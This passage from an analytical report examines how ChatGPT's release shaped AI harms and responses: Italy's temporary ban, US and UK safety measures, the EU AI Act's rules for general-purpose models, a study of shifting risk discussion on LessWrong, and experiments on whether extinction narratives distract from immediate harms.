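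ChatGPT's bad answers outnumber the extra harms they cause, because some users would have found equally bad advice elsewhere. Publicity explains only part of people's exposure to these answers, since most of ChatGPT's current users arrived after its first year.

### What governments did

Italy provides the clearest case of public attention leading to safeguards. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a check on users' ages. The regulator would have had little reason to intervene if hardly anyone had used ChatGPT.

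The open letters of 2023 had less direct effect. No major developer is known to have paused its work because of the March letter. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not commit them to any action.

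On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety testing to the government. Two days later Britain opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States also announced government institutes to test advanced models. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude before its release.

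Some of the safeguards that public attention helped create didn't last. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his administration later renamed the American institute and gave it a narrower role with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. The institutes' early tests also relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

### How the EU AI Act came to cover models

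The European Union's AI Act is the most durable of these responses. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a law about how AI is used. It would ban a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. The main requirement for chatbots would be to make clear to users that they were talking to a machine.

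This approach suited LLMs poorly because they have no single use, so lawmakers gradually added rules for the models themselves.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2021 to May 2022 | Member states' drafts begin to address general-purpose AI |
| December 2022 | Member states agree a position that would extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for developers of foundation models |
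| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on separate rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act comes into force, with most duties to follow in stages |
| August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose models start to apply |
| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the duties for high-risk uses |

EU member states adopted their position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but they had been working on it for months. Lawmakers therefore knew about the gap in the rules for general-purpose systems before the public did. ChatGPT probably helped turn a vague plan for these systems into specific duties for the companies that build the models. It also raised the commercial stakes. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, partly because they wanted European developers to be able to compete.

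Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. By the estimates given earlier, training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of that threshold, and training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold.

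The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. The National Law Review (July 2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also added a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people, which applies from 2 December 2026. The rules for models, a late addition to the law, took effect more than two years before the high-risk duties at the centre of the original proposal.

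It is much harder to show that any of these measures reduced harm. The model rules have applied for only 16 months, and accidents that tests prevented leave no record. The Act clearly changed companies' legal duties, but its effect on the risk, though reasonable to expect, is still mostly unproven.

### Which dangers people discuss

Protection is less useful if it targets the wrong danger. The LessWrong study mentioned at the start of the report tested whether ChatGPT changed the kind of risk people discussed on the forum. It used 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before the release and the year after. After reading a sample, the researchers distinguished abstract risks, such as a superintelligence that destroys humanity while pursuing its goal, from tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware.

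They then wrote 32 example sentences for each kind and used a small language model to turn the sentences and posts into vectors. Each post got two scores, one for each kind, based 70% on its closest match among that kind's examples and 30% on its average similarity to all of them. The higher score decided the label. On 40 posts that people also labelled, the method's label matched their final decision 85% of the time.

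The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after ChatGPT's release. Among only the posts with the clearest scores, the effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.41, meaning the average moved by 0.41 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average later post was more tangible than about 66% of earlier ones. The effect around GPT-4's release was smaller, at 0.29, and disappeared under stricter tests.

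One of the example sentences for tangible risk mentioned ChatGPT by name. Posts from before the release couldn't name it, so the method may have partly detected a new word instead of a new concern. The comparison also has no control group, and the periods around the two releases overlap. A moderate shift is still likely, but most posts remained closer to abstract risk.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

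Many critics feared that the wider public's attention would shift to extinction and away from the risks AI already posed. They argued that newspapers, legislators and funders have limited time and money, so attention to extinction leaves less for other problems. In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and replies with a defense of discussing existential risk.

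Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. Their three experiments involved 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. They then rated different outcomes of AI. In the third and largest experiment, all groups thought immediate harms such as bias and misinformation were more likely than existential ones.

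Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The reported *p*-value for that difference implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the third experiment doesn't support a fall as large as the one in the second.

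The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate two dangers highly, while a newspaper editor has to choose which one to put on the front page.

Institutions' actions in 2023 were mixed. Biden's executive order covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four discussions about risks concerned dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and only one covered harms to society such as unfairness. The critics' case is stronger for that summit than for public opinion or funding as a whole.

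Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents. If they are right, campaigners who want protection against catastrophe may get more support by starting with harms closer to people's lives.

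### Why the overall effect is unsettled

The evidence for each route is strong at the start and gets weaker closer to actual harm.

| Route | Documented | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Google sped up its reviews and accepted more risk after ChatGPT | How many harms followed, and how much later the rush would otherwise have come |
| Exposure | Mass use overwhelmed Stack Overflow's volunteers | How much extra harm chatbots cause compared with what people would have used instead |
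| Protection | Regulators and lawmakers imposed new duties | How much harm those duties have prevented |
| Direction of concern | LessWrong posts became moderately more tangible, and headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce other worries | Whether these changes led to better or worse protection |

Public attention probably increased the total harm from everyday errors, because use grew so much. Whether it raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe is unclear, because nobody can yet measure the effects of competition and new safeguards well enough. Suppose competition raised the yearly chance of a disaster by 20%. If new safeguards then cut that chance by 10%, the net effect would be an 8% increase (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If they cut it by 25%, the net effect would be a 10% decrease (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90).

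People who worry about AI disagree about whether ChatGPT's release was well timed. Some think a boom was inevitable once the models were good enough, and that it was better for the public to start paying attention in 2022, while the systems were still fairly weak. Others reply that safety researchers could already study GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT came out, so they learned little from the release, and the money it attracted left them less time before much more powerful systems arrived. Which view is right depends on how much later the boom would otherwise have come, and on whether governments and researchers would have used the extra time without public pressure.
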